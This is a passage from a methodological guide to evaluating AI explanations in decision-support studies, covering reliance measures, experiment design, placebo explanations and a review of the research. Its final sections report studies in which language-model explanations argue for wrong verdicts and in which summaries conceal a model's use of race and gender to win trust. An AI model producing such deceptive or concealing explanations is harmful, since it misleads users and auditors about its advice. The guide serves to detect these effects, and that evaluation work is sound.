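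It is hard to know what the rational user could have worked out, because real cases contain text or images and each one may be unique. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming the rational user knows the recorded outcome of every unique case. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking on separate data that the groups aren't too narrow.

The upper limit would be 92, since the rational user would be right whenever either the officer or the model was. A rational user who could accept advice only 30 times would get 90. The reliance loss would then be 2 and the discrimination loss 12, instead of 4 and 2. Because the choice of limit can change which problem seems larger, an evaluator should report the split for both limits.

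This matters for Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three published experiments, because its main results use the upper limit. They report that their conclusions also held with the grouped cases. One of the experiments was Bansal and co-authors' study, in which explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. On law-school admission questions, people working with the model did better than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants accepted advice more often than the rational user would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the model is likely to fail, for example by showing how its past recommendations compared with the correct answers.

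In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even the rational user gained little from adding a person's judgement to the model's. The experiment could show whether people accepted enough of the model's advice, but it was poorly suited to testing whether a person and a model together do better than the model alone.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice performed about as well as those who saw it immediately. But the rational baseline was slightly lower for those who answered first, so they did better relative to what was achievable, a difference the raw scores alone don't show.

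Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance counts accepting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. The objection applies to the reliance level, which measures only how often someone follows advice that differs from her own answer. It doesn't apply to the benchmarks, because the rational user also scores points for rejecting wrong advice.

A better objection is that the rational user knows from the start that the model is usually wrong about the self-employed, which a real officer would have to learn. Discrimination loss therefore includes both failure to use information and lack of experience, which need different remedies.

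### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 and reduced 729 search results to 22 papers. Applied to the loan officer, the measures they found most often would give these results:

| Measure | Papers using it | The officer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 14% to 70%, depending on the formula |
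| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 0.50 |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 10% to 25%, depending on the formula |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | 86% |
| Switch fraction | 8 | 68% |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 | 68% |

Both results are 68% by coincidence. She switched in 30 of the 44 disagreements and ended up right in 30, but they weren't the same 30.

The review included only papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, so practice in the field as a whole is probably worse. Twenty of the 22 papers used crowd workers or other people without relevant expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance, which is the larger part of the officer's problem.

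The papers take three views of what appropriate reliance means. Ten take the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. This is the only option when people see the advice before giving an answer of their own. It also counts every wrong decision that the model failed to prevent, which matters because an applicant wrongly refused by a bank may not care whether the officer or the model made the mistake first. But someone who pays no attention to the advice can still appear to rely on it.

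Another ten papers take the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. These measures are better for studying how people respond when the model contradicts them, which is usually what an evaluator of explanations wants to know. They are poorly suited to finding out whether people become careless when the model agrees with them, because they leave out all such cases.

The remaining two papers take the dominance view, which measures how strongly the model changes people's decisions and whether the changes are for better or worse. Dominance strength is the share of all cases in which the person changed her answer, which is 30% for the officer. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. Hers is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.60. This view keeps all eight combinations, but its terms can be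 confusing because accepting a useful correction is called "beneficial over-reliance", while most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes.

Campagner and colleagues extend this view with measures of particular biases. Their self-anchoring measure divides the odds that a person refuses a useful correction by the odds of accepting one, both calculated over all cases. The officer's score is (8/92) / (24/76), or about 0.28. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, the score for MRI scans was 6.94, meaning those clinicians kept their own wrong answers far more often than they let the AI correct them. Measuring only over-reliance would have missed this.

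All three views assume that advice is either right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* relaxes this assumption for tasks where some wrong answers are better than others, judging advice by whether it would improve on the person's first answer. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for longer text from language models, where a person might keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. They also mention work by Morrison and co-authors on cases where the explanation is wrong but the advice is right, or the reverse. Recording whether the explanation is right would double the number of combinations to 16.

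An evaluator can avoid committing to one view by publishing the number of cases in each of the eight combinations. Readers can then calculate almost every measure of yes-or-no decisions described here. They can't calculate the rational benchmark from those totals, so she should also publish each decision and what the person could see when making it.

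## Designing the study with human participants

The same explanation can look helpful in one experiment and useless in another. The result depends on what the evaluator asks people to do, what she compares their answers with, and how often the model is right.

### Choosing the task

People may use an explanation differently when they have a decision to make than when they are asked to predict a model's output. If a bank tests explanations by asking its loan officers to predict the model's output, which is quick and easy to score, the results may not show whether the explanations would improve the officers' loan decisions.

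*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of task with a simulated AI system that classified meals from photographs by whether fat made up more than a certain share of their nutrients. The system explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers. In the other, 102 people classified the meals on their own account, and 65 of them received both the system's advice and its explanations.

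| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the system: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Judging meals: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging meals: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not indicate that people would catch more of the system's mistakes with similar meals than with ingredient lists. People who judged the meals preferred the lists, even though they caught fewer mistakes with them. People who did the prediction task preferred the similar meals, but nobody could have known that these were the better explanation without running the second experiment.

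Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict the system's output, but can ignore it when they judge a meal. They also had 11 people think aloud while judging meals, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. This evidence covers only one topic and two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that prediction tests always mislead, but researchers who want to make claims about decisions should measure decisions.

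Even with the right task and the right people, details of the study design can reverse the result. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a model had found hard to classify. The model's risk score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts and retailer. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, as in the analysts' normal work, and let the analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague.

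This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, and adding explanations did not reliably raise it further. Explanations also increased the time analysts spent on each purchase from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. One possibility is that analysts who expect little fraud do badly when half the purchases are fraudulent.

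Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured what the company cares about, which is money:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

With the values they chose, letting through a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, and blocking a genuine one costs $80. By this measure, the score made little difference (8.9% with it and 9.5% without). The analysts were more accurate because they blocked fewer genuine purchases, but they caught hardly any more of the expensive fraud.

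### Choosing the comparison groups

An evaluator needs four results to interpret a study of explained advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, they were:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 46% |
| People with advice | 68% |
| People with advice and explanations | 74% |
| The simulated system alone | 75% |

Without the group that received advice but no explanations, the researchers would have found a gain of 28 points and might have credited all of it to the explanations. The advice accounts for 22 of those points and the explanations for the other six. The last row requires no extra participants, and it shows that people with explanations did about as well as someone would by accepting every piece of advice.

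Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study by Lundberg and co-authors for omitting the advice-only group. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, using either the patient's data alone or the data plus a model's predictions and explanations. They did better with the model, but the predictions might have helped as much without the explanations. Some evaluators also add a group that sees uninformative explanations.

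The groups should differ only in what the evaluator wants to test. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with a language model or another person stated a preference first, while those without advice went straight to their final decision. Advice didn't change how much people gave, but this comparison also includes any effect of stating a preference first.

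If the same people see several versions, the order of the versions should vary between participants. The three fraud analysts saw the purchases first without the score, then with it, and then with explanations. Practice might therefore explain some of the speed they gained when the score was added, although it can't explain why they slowed down again when the explanations appeared.

### How the model's accuracy decides the result

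Suppose an explanation makes people accept 90% of a model's advice instead of 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Each case has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. If p is the share of advice that is right and a is the share people accept:

correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

| The model is right | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Apparent effect |
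|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | None |
| 30% of the time | 42% | 34% | −8 points |

The explanation has the same effect on behaviour in every row, and it never helps anyone tell right advice from wrong. An evaluator could report a large benefit, no effect or harm just by choosing different cases. Calling the result "appropriate reliance" doesn't solve the problem, because *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* defines it as a final decision that matches the experts' answer, which is the same as accuracy in a task with two answers and fixed advice.

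The evaluator should therefore report decisions separately for right and wrong advice. If she includes extra wrong advice to get enough cases, as Schemmer and colleagues did, she can weight the results to match the model's normal accuracy. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, and people accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, their expected accuracy with the real model is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%.

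That calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a model that made fewer errors, but they may not. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy even though nobody had told them what it was. In another, people followed the advice more when researchers claimed a higher accuracy, although the real accuracy stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore tell participants the same thing about the model's accuracy as its eventual users will be told, and report what they said.

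### Whether people should answer before they see the advice

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Most measures of appropriate reliance require this first answer, but several experiments suggest that giving it makes people less willing to accept advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. The second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

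Answering first made people less likely to accept both good and bad advice. On the findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who answered first were right slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%), but more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%). These differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Overall accuracy was 90% and 91%, but only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked nothing on any X-ray would have scored 93%.

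Kokje and colleagues found a similar trade-off in three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People were less likely to follow the advice when they saw it only after giving a first answer that it contradicted. Delaying advice could reduce over-reliance, but people also rejected more correct advice, and their overall performance didn't reliably change.

A study that includes only wrong advice will miss this drawback. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty and received wrong advice from a supposed AI system. Across the paper's two experiments, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. That is a good reason to worry about showing advice first, but it doesn't show that answering first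 is better when most of the advice is right.

The evaluator should have participants see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision, whichever matches how people will use it at work. Agudo and colleagues give the example of RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. An experiment in which they had to decide before seeing the assessment would probably underestimate how often they accept its errors. To also learn what people would decide alone, the evaluator can give the same cases to a separate group without advice.

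### Making sure people try and understand

Participants who click through the questions as fast as possible can make a good explanation look useless. Kokje and colleagues paid people about £9 an hour and promised a bonus to the most accurate 10%. A bonus should reward good decisions rather than agreement with the model, and if one kind of mistake costs the bank more, it should also reduce the participant's bonus more. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice made people less willing to withhold judgement even when they were paid for accuracy.

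A comprehension check tests whether people understand the task before they start. Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists ten questions about the task and the AI's output, and had them correct their answers until all were right. Such a check is particularly useful when the screen shows probabilities, which people can easily misread.

Attention checks need more care because they can interfere with what the study measures. As a check, Kokje and colleagues showed participants a man's face and a woman's face with AI advice that the two matched. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. People who fail may not be paying attention, but they may also be relying too much on the AI, which is the behaviour the study was meant to measure. A check unrelated to the advice would avoid this problem.

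*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) required participants to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted before they could continue. This ensures that they read the explanation, but a busy loan officer might not. The result would therefore show how useful an explanation is to people who have to study it.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

The bank's evaluator could measure accuracy, speed, confidence, trust and a dozen kinds of reliance. If she ran 12 independent tests of an explanation that did nothing, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 46%. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

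She can avoid this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main measure, the comparison, the sample size and the rules for excluding people before she collects any data. She can still look for unexpected patterns if she labels them as unexpected. Fogliato and colleagues did this with their result that seeing the AI's assessment first mattered less for life-threatening findings than for others.

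The report should also state how many people the evaluator excluded from each group. If explanations are tedious and the least patient people give up, those who remain may do better than the comparison group for that reason alone.

### Counting people as well as answers

Twenty answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from 20 people. For example, a cautious officer will often reject advice across her cases, so her answers resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people.

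Ignoring the correlation among each person's answers can make a chance result look reliable. Buçinca and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations, using 24 answers from each of 84 people. Their reported statistics suggest that they analyzed these as about 2,000 independent answers. If the ICC was 0.05, a rough correction would more than halve the test statistic, and the six-point gain from explanations would no longer be statistically reliable. They report repeating both experiments with the same main results, which is somewhat reassuring. The 15-point difference between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, because that test compared results within each person.

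One solution is a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between cases. Kokje and colleagues used one because some pairs of faces are harder than others. The number of cases also matters, since a study with thousands of participants but only ten loan applications provides little evidence about other applications.

### A worked sample-size calculation

Suppose officers with advice alone make the right decision 70% of the time, and the bank would consider explanations worthwhile if they raised this to 75%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If every answer were independent, she would need:

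answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,247

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each officer judges 20 applications, this suggests 63 officers per group. But their answers are not independent, so she has to multiply the number of answers by:

1 + (answers per person − 1) × ICC = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

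She now needs about 2,432 answers per group, which takes 122 officers. Doubling the number of applications to 40 per officer would reduce this only to 92 officers, because each further answer from the same person adds less information. The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption, and a small pilot study would give a better estimate.

A researcher needs many participants to learn whether people catch a model's errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, an officer who reviews 20 applications sees only four pieces of wrong advice. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of wrong advice that officers accept would take about 449 officers per group. Raees and Papangelis found that studies had around 309 participants in total on average, so many experiments are probably too small to detect modest changes in over-reliance.

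### Showing that an explanation makes no meaningful difference

When a test finds no reliable difference, the explanation may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference that would matter, such as five points. Afterward, she calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, she can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

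In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, the fraud analysts were right 83.2% of the time with explanations from LIME and 82.2% with the score alone, with 500 purchases in each group. A simple calculation gives an interval of about −3 to +5 points for the difference, and the interval would be wider if it accounted for only three people making all the decisions. The results therefore don't rule out a three-point gain in accuracy, which could matter to a company.

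Equivalence tests also need larger samples. If the bank set a margin of five points and there were no true difference, it would need 141 officers per group instead of 122 to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

### Crowd workers and professionals

Most researchers recruit members of the public online because it may be impossible to find enough professionals, such as hundreds of loan officers. Agudo and colleagues did so partly because earlier work on automated decisions in justice had found that the public and professionals behaved alike. That may be true of tasks that depend on reading testimony, but it is less likely for tasks that depend on training. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study knew which findings were life-threatening and seemed to rely less on the AI's flags for those. This pattern would not have appeared in a study of people who couldn't tell which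 findings were urgent.

If only a few professionals are available, the evaluator can have each person work both with and without explanations, on different cases and in random order. She can then compare each person's results under the two conditions, so differences between people matter less. The results will still depend heavily on who takes part, and three people can't represent a profession. She could also recruit people online who have relevant experience. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a trial registered in 2026, set a target of at least 200 people with a year or more of formal responsibility for leading others.

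Participants recruited online may now have a language model answer for them. Buçinca and colleagues used questions such as "What color is the sky?" to exclude careless participants, but any current language model can answer that. An evaluator could supervise some sessions and check whether the results differ from those of unsupervised participants.

A language model can help the evaluator find confusing instructions before a study, but it shouldn't replace participants altogether. Hong and Roth found that a language-model judge often disagreed with people about what GPT-4 would answer. A language model also doesn't get tired or worry about losing its job, so it can't show how loan officers would use the explanations.

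### Designs that other researchers can reuse

In 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to draft experiments that others could adapt. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, describe three:

| Purpose | What participants do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a decision | Nurses choose which patient gets a free intensive-care bed, then see the AI's ranking and choose again | Ranking alone, or with one of two kinds of explanation |
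| Improving a model | Medical experts correct a model that classifies images of tumours | Corrections made with and without explanations |
| Checking a hiring system for fairness | Applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs look at different interfaces and answer questions | Several types of explanation |

The intensive-care design is the most complete. It sets the AI's accuracy at 80%, reports results separately for right and wrong advice, and measures how far down the correct ranking the chosen patient was, so small errors count less than large ones. Its main limitation is that every nurse chooses a patient before seeing the AI's ranking, which would be a problem if hospitals planned to show the ranking first.

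A useful second measure in the tumour design is whether the experts' corrections improve the model. The researchers retrain the model with the corrections and test it on new images. Stumpf and colleagues suggest including three mistakes among 20 images, because participants might lose trust in a model that made many more. But with only three mistakes per expert, a difference would be hard to detect unless many experts took part.

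The hiring design is weaker because it relies mostly on people's opinions of the system's fairness and the explanations. A better test would be to train one version of the system to penalise applicants for something irrelevant, such as a gap in employment for parental leave, and count how many participants discover it. The seminar's participants also note that crowd workers could play applicants more easily than hiring managers.

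### A checklist for judging someone else's study

- Did participants do the task that the conclusion is about, or only predict the model's output or rate the explanation?
- Was there a group with advice but no explanation? Without one, the study can't show what the explanation added.
- How accurate was the model alone, and how well would someone do by giving the same answer every time?
- How often was the model right on the test cases, and what did participants hear about its accuracy?
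- Are the results reported separately for right and wrong advice?
- Did people see the advice at the same point as they would in practice?
- Did any attention check force people to study the explanation, or exclude those who relied on the model too much?
- Did the researchers choose the main measure and the exclusion rules before collecting data?
- How many people took part, how many cases did each person judge, and did the analysis allow for repeated answers?
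- If the study claims that explanations made no difference, how large an effect could it rule out?
- Do the participants know what the intended users know, and how did the researchers check that people gave the answers?

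## Detecting explanations that persuade without informing

Suppose a bank adds written explanations to its loan model's advice, and its loan officers start to accept the advice more often. If they accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, and are no better at telling the two apart, the explanations have persuaded them without informing them.

To detect explanations that persuade without informing, an evaluator has to include cases in which the model is wrong. Otherwise, she will count all persuasion as success. She should calculate sensitivity (how well people tell right advice from wrong) separately from bias (how willing they are to accept any advice). She also needs a group that sees explanations with no useful content, because people may respond to having an explanation regardless of its content.

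For example, suppose officers who see only the advice accept 70% of it when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Their sensitivity is 0.52 and their bias is −0.26, where a negative value means a lean towards accepting. A second group, who also see explanations, accepts 82% and 64%. Sensitivity barely changes, at 0.56, while bias moves to −0.64. A third group sees explanations written for other applicants and accepts 80% and 62%, almost the same as the second group. The content of the explanations therefore explains little of their effect. If the second group had accepted 82% of right advice and only 40% of wrong advice, sensitivity would have been 1.17, and the comparison with the third group would have shown that the content helped.

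### Placebo explanations

In a 1978 experiment, Langer and co-authors approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason and 94% when told that the requester was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could have the same effect. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to choose meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones, such as how the app would calculate calorie needs. The third saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the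 algorithm required them.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it had processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that the researchers described these results without testing them statistically. The placebo also wasn't completely empty, because it included a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise alone might have persuaded them. The researchers could have tested this by showing the same promise to the group without explanations.

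Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. For a loan model, the placebo could be a sentence that restates the decision as if it were a reason, or an explanation that belongs to another applicant. Another applicant's explanation has the length and style of a real one, but a loan officer will notice if it refers to a mortgage that her applicant doesn't have. If the explanation is a ranked list of features, the evaluator can avoid this by keeping the applicant's own details and shuffling their scores.

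If people realize that the placebo explanation is uninformative, they may reject more advice, and the real explanation will look better than it should. In an image-classification experiment, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An evaluator can ask a few people in a pilot study to rate how sensible the real and placebo explanations seem, and revise the placebo if it scores much lower.

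Even placebo explanations that sound plausible don't always raise acceptance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave explanations that sounded plausible but had little to do with its prediction, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. An evaluator therefore has to measure the size of the placebo effect for her own task.

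The description of the system can also have a placebo effect. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two experiments in which people solved word puzzles without AI help. Those who believed an adaptive AI was supporting them expected to do better, and their expectations were still higher afterward. All groups in a study of explanations should therefore read the same description of the model.

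### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how several kinds of language model explanation affect people who can't easily check the answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. These participants would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

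Each of the 125 participants saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was right and earned $3 plus $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, one also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and one saw summaries of the traces. The fourth group saw a justification of each answer written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and the fifth saw V3's arguments both for and against each answer.

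The first two columns below are the percentages that Palod and colleagues report, and the last two are calculated from them with the signal detection formulas. The percentages for some groups differ in another of the paper's tables, but too little to matter here.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
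| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments make people better at telling right answers from wrong. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answers, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. If traces only persuaded people, both shares would have risen. People who saw traces told right answers from wrong about as well as people who saw two-sided arguments, and both groups were 60.4% accurate. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance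 of wrong ones, though by less than two-sided arguments did.

One-sided justifications come closest to the failure the researchers describe. They made people more willing to accept answers in general, but they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, compared with about four for wrong answers.

The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest for people who saw only the answers (47.3%), followed by those who also saw one-sided justifications (43.9%), traces (41.9%) or two-sided arguments (40.9%). Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it. But the other groups knew no more about the subjects, so this implies that the explanations helped.

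None of these comparisons is secure, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, twice the gap between two-sided arguments and no explanation. For sensitivity, the margin is about 0.5, which exceeds the largest gap in the table, 0.42. Only the increases in accepted right answers with traces and with one-sided justifications exceed their margins. They do so narrowly, and the margins are not corrected for repeated answers from the same people. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so half of the judgements of wrong answers were also about the same two problems.

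A study would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54.2% to 46.9% in the share of wrong answers people accept. At four such judgements per person, that is more than 180 people per group instead of 25.

If the percentages held up, the better choice between traces and two-sided arguments would depend on the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. With a model that is right 20% of the time, the figures would be 52% and 56%.

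Two-sided arguments still deserve a larger study. Sensitivity was slightly higher with them than with one-sided justifications, and people were no more willing to accept answers than without an explanation. But a language model can also write objections to a right answer. In one example, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the arguments against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. Objections can help people judge an answer only if they are usually stronger against wrong answers than against right ones. An evaluator could test this by having experts rate the objections without knowing which answers are right.

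Objections may also confuse people who know the subject. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of R1's answers correctly without an explanation but only 61.5% with two-sided arguments. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with traces. Each percentage comes from only part of a group's 200 judgements, so the pattern should be tested in another study before it guides the choice of explanation.

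After each judgement, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces, even though DeepSeek-V3 had written the justifications without seeing R1's reasoning. R1 wrote the traces while working towards its answers, though traces aren't always faithful.

The helpfulness ratings are also stronger evidence of persuasion than the averages. The published percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. Either way, a developer who chose explanations by their helpfulness ratings would be selecting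 the ones whose answers people accept, whether or not those answers are right.

### True but misleading explanations

An explanation can be entirely true and still give people no way to judge the model. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone will pass (94.8%) but sounds impressive without that comparison.

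In the experiment, 83 people in three groups predicted the exam results of eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, along with the real exam results of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. None of the added information revealed that the model used only race and gender.

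People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust than the first group and more satisfaction with the explanation than either of the other groups. Both groups with extra information rated the model as fairer across race than the first group did (4.8 vs. 3.9 out of 7), but ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ reliably. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group raised problems with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. No one in any group completely worked out the model's rule.

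Correll and colleagues also report that 89.3% of the third group's mistakes came from following the model, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. This higher share doesn't show that the third group made more mistakes. The share rises when people agree with the model more, because someone who always agrees can make only the model's mistakes.

Everyone in the study saw the same discriminatory model, so the results can't show whether the extra information would have raised support for a fair model more, less or equally. To test whether people can tell good models from bad ones, an evaluator should include both, just as she includes both right and wrong answers. The groups also differed in both the amount and the kind of information they saw, so it's hard to say whether the charts, the similar candidates or the amount of detail caused the effect.

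A short explanation can also mislead people if it leaves out what they would object to. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) used a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which all the law students consulted for the study wanted it to ignore. Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of three summaries of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

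| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Summary with none of these | 70% |
| Summary with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. All three summaries gave the same output as the model for at least 97% of defendants. They could do this without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with both. Measuring how often a summary matched the model's outputs therefore did not reveal the problem. The researchers had even told the students that the summaries described correlations, not causes.

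In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different summaries, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one student trusted the model. This design is useful for auditors, who need to ask about the factors that worry them instead of accepting whichever summary the developer provides. Developers can also manipulate explanation methods, so auditors should test the model directly too.

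### Explanations of false claims

Language models can also generate arguments for false claims. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines and other statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation supported it.

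A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more convincing, but most of the change in belief came from the verdicts alone.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't preregistered this comparison, and the rating scale may account for some of the difference. Someone who initially rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings are on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations have more room to change them. An evaluator could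 reduce this problem by comparing only headlines that people initially rated near the middle.

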